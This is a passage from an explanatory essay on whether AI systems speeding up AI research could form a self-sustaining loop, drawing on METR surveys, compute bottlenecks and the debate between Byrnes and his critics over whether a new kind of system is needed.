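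| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Self-sustaining at threefold yearly progress? | At tenfold yearly progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | No | No |
| 2 times | 4% | No | No |
| 4 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 12 times | 16% | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows match the range technical workers reported in a METR survey. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes how quickly people do their tasks, whereas research also needs experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for work other than final training runs. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but nobody outside the companies has the data to be sure.

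The effect of better models on research is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which a model from April 2026 beat people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

A loop that passes the threshold can drop below it again. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would halve the computing needed, and then progress would stop until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first gains in areas where results are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. They think rapid progress limited to mathematics, software and similar fields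 is more likely in the near term than rapid progress in every field. Chalmers foresaw this gap between an ability that improves itself and the abilities people care about.

Two of the economists, in a note published by METR (2026), add that shortages of data, computing or experiments could each stall an acceleration, but that the evidence for any one of these is not overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Here as elsewhere, extrapolation can show that the loop has strengthened so far, but a shortage that hasn't started to matter yet doesn't show up in the data. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent.

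### If the step needs a new kind of system

Some researchers think these trends measure the wrong thing, because language models will never get far beyond people however much they speed up research. Byrnes, who doubts that a model with fixed weights can learn as people do over years, expects a different kind of system to make the step. Even so, he thinks very little further research will be needed to get from the first such system that does impressive things language models can't do to superintelligence. In an analogy he admits is imperfect, today's language models are like the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played respectably until a better method surpassed them.

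Byrnes's critics draw a different lesson from board games, where programs took many years to progress through the range of human ability. They also expect any new system to learn partly from human data, as language models do, which would make its progress more gradual. By the time such a system arrived, language models might be doing a large share of human work, so the world would already have changed a great deal. Byrnes replies that learning partly by imitation would hold the system back, because a learner that automatically repeats what it hears has less reason to work out whether it makes sense.

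It is unclear how long it would take to find a new method. Companies have little reason to search hard while enlarging and retraining language models still improves them. If that stopped working, they could assign an unprecedented number of researchers and a great deal of computing to finding something else. AI systems could also help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system with only narrow skills might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, or of updating its weights during use, while trying to raise its benchmark scores. Such a discovery would supply much of what Byrnes says is missing.

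A search of this kind would still need a way to recognise success. Researchers can measure within hours whether a change makes training use less compute, but testing whether a system keeps learning over months of work could take months, unless they find a shorter test that predicts the result. Faster AI researchers would propose more candidates, but they would not shorten the months-long test.
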